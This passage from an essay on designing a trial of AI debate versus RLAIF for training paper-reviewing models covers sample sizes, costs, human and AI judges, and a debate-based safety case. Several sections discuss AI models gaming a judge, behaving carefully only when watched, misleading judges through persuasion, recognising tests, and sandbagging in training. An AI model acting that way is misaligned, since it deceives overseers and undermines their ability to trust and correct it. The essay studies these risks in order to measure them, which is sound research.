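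Comparing several arms increases the number of papers needed, because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard for the strongest result. With three comparisons, detecting a two-point difference at the strictest step would require about 9,800 separate papers per arm. The researchers can avoid this correction for their main question by naming one comparison in advance, such as debate against RLAIF.

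Using several versions of each paper saves less work than it seems to. The standard adjustment, given in *GYROval* (2026), multiplies the required sample size by 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of versions per paper and ρ measures how similar their scores are. With four versions and ρ = 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9, so the trial would need about 3,500 papers with four versions each, or 14,000 versions in total, instead of 7,350 separate papers.

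No number of papers can make up for too few training runs. A large test can show that one trained model is better than another, but the better one may have had a lucky run. Suppose the final accuracies of runs with the same method have a standard deviation of one point. Detecting a two-point difference between methods would then take five or six runs per method, even with unlimited papers. Variation between papers adds more uncertainty, so a trial that only just met the minimums for papers and runs would have less than 80% power. Kenton and colleagues had at most four runs per method.

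Grading would also take a lot of time. Four arms with 7,350 reviews each produce 29,400 reviews, or 4,900 hours of work at ten minutes per review. Language models could do most of the matching between reviews and planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different companies, which all agreed on 93.5% of first-round decisions. But the models may share the weaknesses that the proposer has learned to exploit in the judge, so experts should recheck a random sample from every arm.

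A first trial should therefore aim to detect differences of about five points. It would probably miss a gain as small as the two points debate gained at its peak in mathematics, but it could detect the larger gap that would open if RLAIF's accuracy fell during long training and debate's did not.

### What to measure besides accuracy

The researchers should continue some runs of each arm to twice the planned budget, then test the models again to see whether they are still as accurate.

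Cost per point gained would show whether the improvement is worth buying. Suppose the starting model scores 65%, RLAIF brings it to 71% for $60,000 and then stalls, and debate brings it to 73% for $120,000. On average, RLAIF costs $10,000 per point and debate costs $15,000. But the last two points, which only debate can provide, cost an extra $60,000, or $30,000 each.

The tests should also cover fields absent from training. Zubeldia and colleagues found that a reviewer that had to look up the cited papers was much better than its rivals at catching false citations in astrophysics, but had no such lead in machine learning. A wider test could follow *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which planted errors in 74 papers from eight subjects, including pure mathematics and genomics. A second type of task, such as predicting experimental results, would show whether the model had learned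 to reason more carefully or only to review papers.

Finally, the proposer may be careful only when it expects criticism. Kenton and colleagues told it that an opponent would look for any error in its work, but ordinary users wouldn't give such a warning. Testing every model with and without the warning would show whether the proposer stays careful when it isn't warned. Researchers should count false alarms separately in both cases, since a proposer could also find more planted errors by saying that every paper has errors.

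### Checking the human judges

The main arms use an AI judge, but many proposals for debate rely on people or on models that imitate them. People should therefore also judge a sample of the same debates. Their agreement with the winning side would be poor evidence that that side was right, because AI systems are now very good at persuading people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, AI systems and elite competitive debaters tried to change people's views on British policy. The debaters chose the issues and had time to prepare, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better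 than debaters who had received extra coaching.

These studies used conversations with one persuader, which are more like consultancy than debate, and measured changes of opinion rather than accuracy. An equally persuasive opponent might cancel the effect. The researchers could test this by giving different judges short and long versions of the same debates. If longer arguments make judges more confident but no more accurate, the debates need stricter length limits.

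Each judge should give a verdict and a confidence level before reading the debate and again afterwards. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used this method to count how many people moved from wrong to right and how many moved the other way. A trial could add debates in which the side arguing for the wrong answer has had extra training in persuasion. If judges fail on those, their success on ordinary debates may only mean that the debaters haven't yet learned to mislead them.

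The trial should also combine the separate votes of several judges. In the same study, with weighted voting, human accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But when similar AI judges discussed their verdicts, those in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than those in a wrong minority switched to the correct one.

A judge can also reach the right verdict but come away with a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can influence how the judge interprets true evidence, and so affect later decisions. Judges should therefore also answer a related question that the debaters never discussed. If debate improves the verdict but makes that answer worse, measuring only the verdict would overstate debate's value.

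A test that uses AI judges in place of people should check how closely the AI judges match them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time, while the people were right 70.1% of the time. Higher accuracy doesn't show that the AI judges have the same weaknesses as people, so the test should also compare which debates each group gets wrong.

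### What the trial would mean for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper. A version of the model trained to check papers then debates the paper several times, and the company uses it only if it passes every time. Debate would therefore have to do a job close to reviewing papers.

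The argument rests on four claims, and the trial could test some of them.

| Claim | What the trial could test | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best play | Whether further training of the critic, with the proposer frozen, makes the critic win more often | Whether a model deliberately avoids strategies that would earn more reward |
| Debaters who play this well rarely give wrong answers | The error rate on papers with known flaws, and the accuracy of the judges | Flaws that no debater can find, and questions where nobody knows the right answer |
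| The error rate stays low while the system is in use | Accuracy in new fields and without a critic | Whether the model behaves differently outside tests, and whether continued training corrects this |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Nothing | What the system could do with the errors it still makes |

The trial would provide the most evidence for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues support that claim with theory, because they expect to use the system on questions whose answers nobody can check. They suggest trial debates as evidence about the human judges, but warn that good judgement on checkable questions may not carry over to uncheckable ones. Planted errors do not remove that doubt, and they do not test obfuscated arguments, because each error is at a known place in the paper. A dishonest agent might instead write a paper in which every statement is true but the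 whole is misleading.

Repeated debates may still miss false papers, and they also reject more sound ones. Suppose a false paper has a 20% chance of passing a debate. If the debates are independent, its chance of passing five in a row is 0.03%. But if it passes because the judge consistently misses a particular kind of error, it may pass all five. A sound paper that passes each independent debate with 95% probability passes all five only 77% of the time, so the company would reject almost a quarter of its good papers. The trial could measure both effects by repeating debates on the same papers.

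A trial of this size could not test some of the most important assumptions. A model that recognises the test could behave well during it and differently later. Buhl and colleagues say that having no way to rule out deliberate underperformance in training is a major gap in their argument.

### Which results would count for or against debate

The best result for debate would be a clear lead over both RLAIF and consultancy at the fixed stopping point, using the same total computation. The lead should last when training continues, carry over to new fields, and remain without the warning about a critic. It should also hold on natural errors that experts find later. If debate beat RLAIF but not consultancy, the benefit would probably come from the extra argument rather than the opponent.

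Debate would look uncompetitive if RLAIF with a larger judge did as well for the same money, or if the judge's verdicts improved but the proposer's reviews did not. Many more false alarms would also count against it, even with a higher detection rate, because somebody has to investigate each one.

Finding no difference in a small trial would be weak evidence that the methods perform equally well. With 290 separate papers per arm, the margin of error for the difference is about seven points either way, so either method could still have a substantial advantage. With 7,350 papers per arm, the margin falls to about 1.4 points, before allowing for variation between runs, and a result near zero would be real evidence that debate adds little on this task.

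The result would be hardest to interpret if RLAIF reached the higher peak but debate was ahead at the end. A developer who can afford regular expert checks should then choose RLAIF and stop training early, while one who can't would do better with debate, even though debate's best model is worse.
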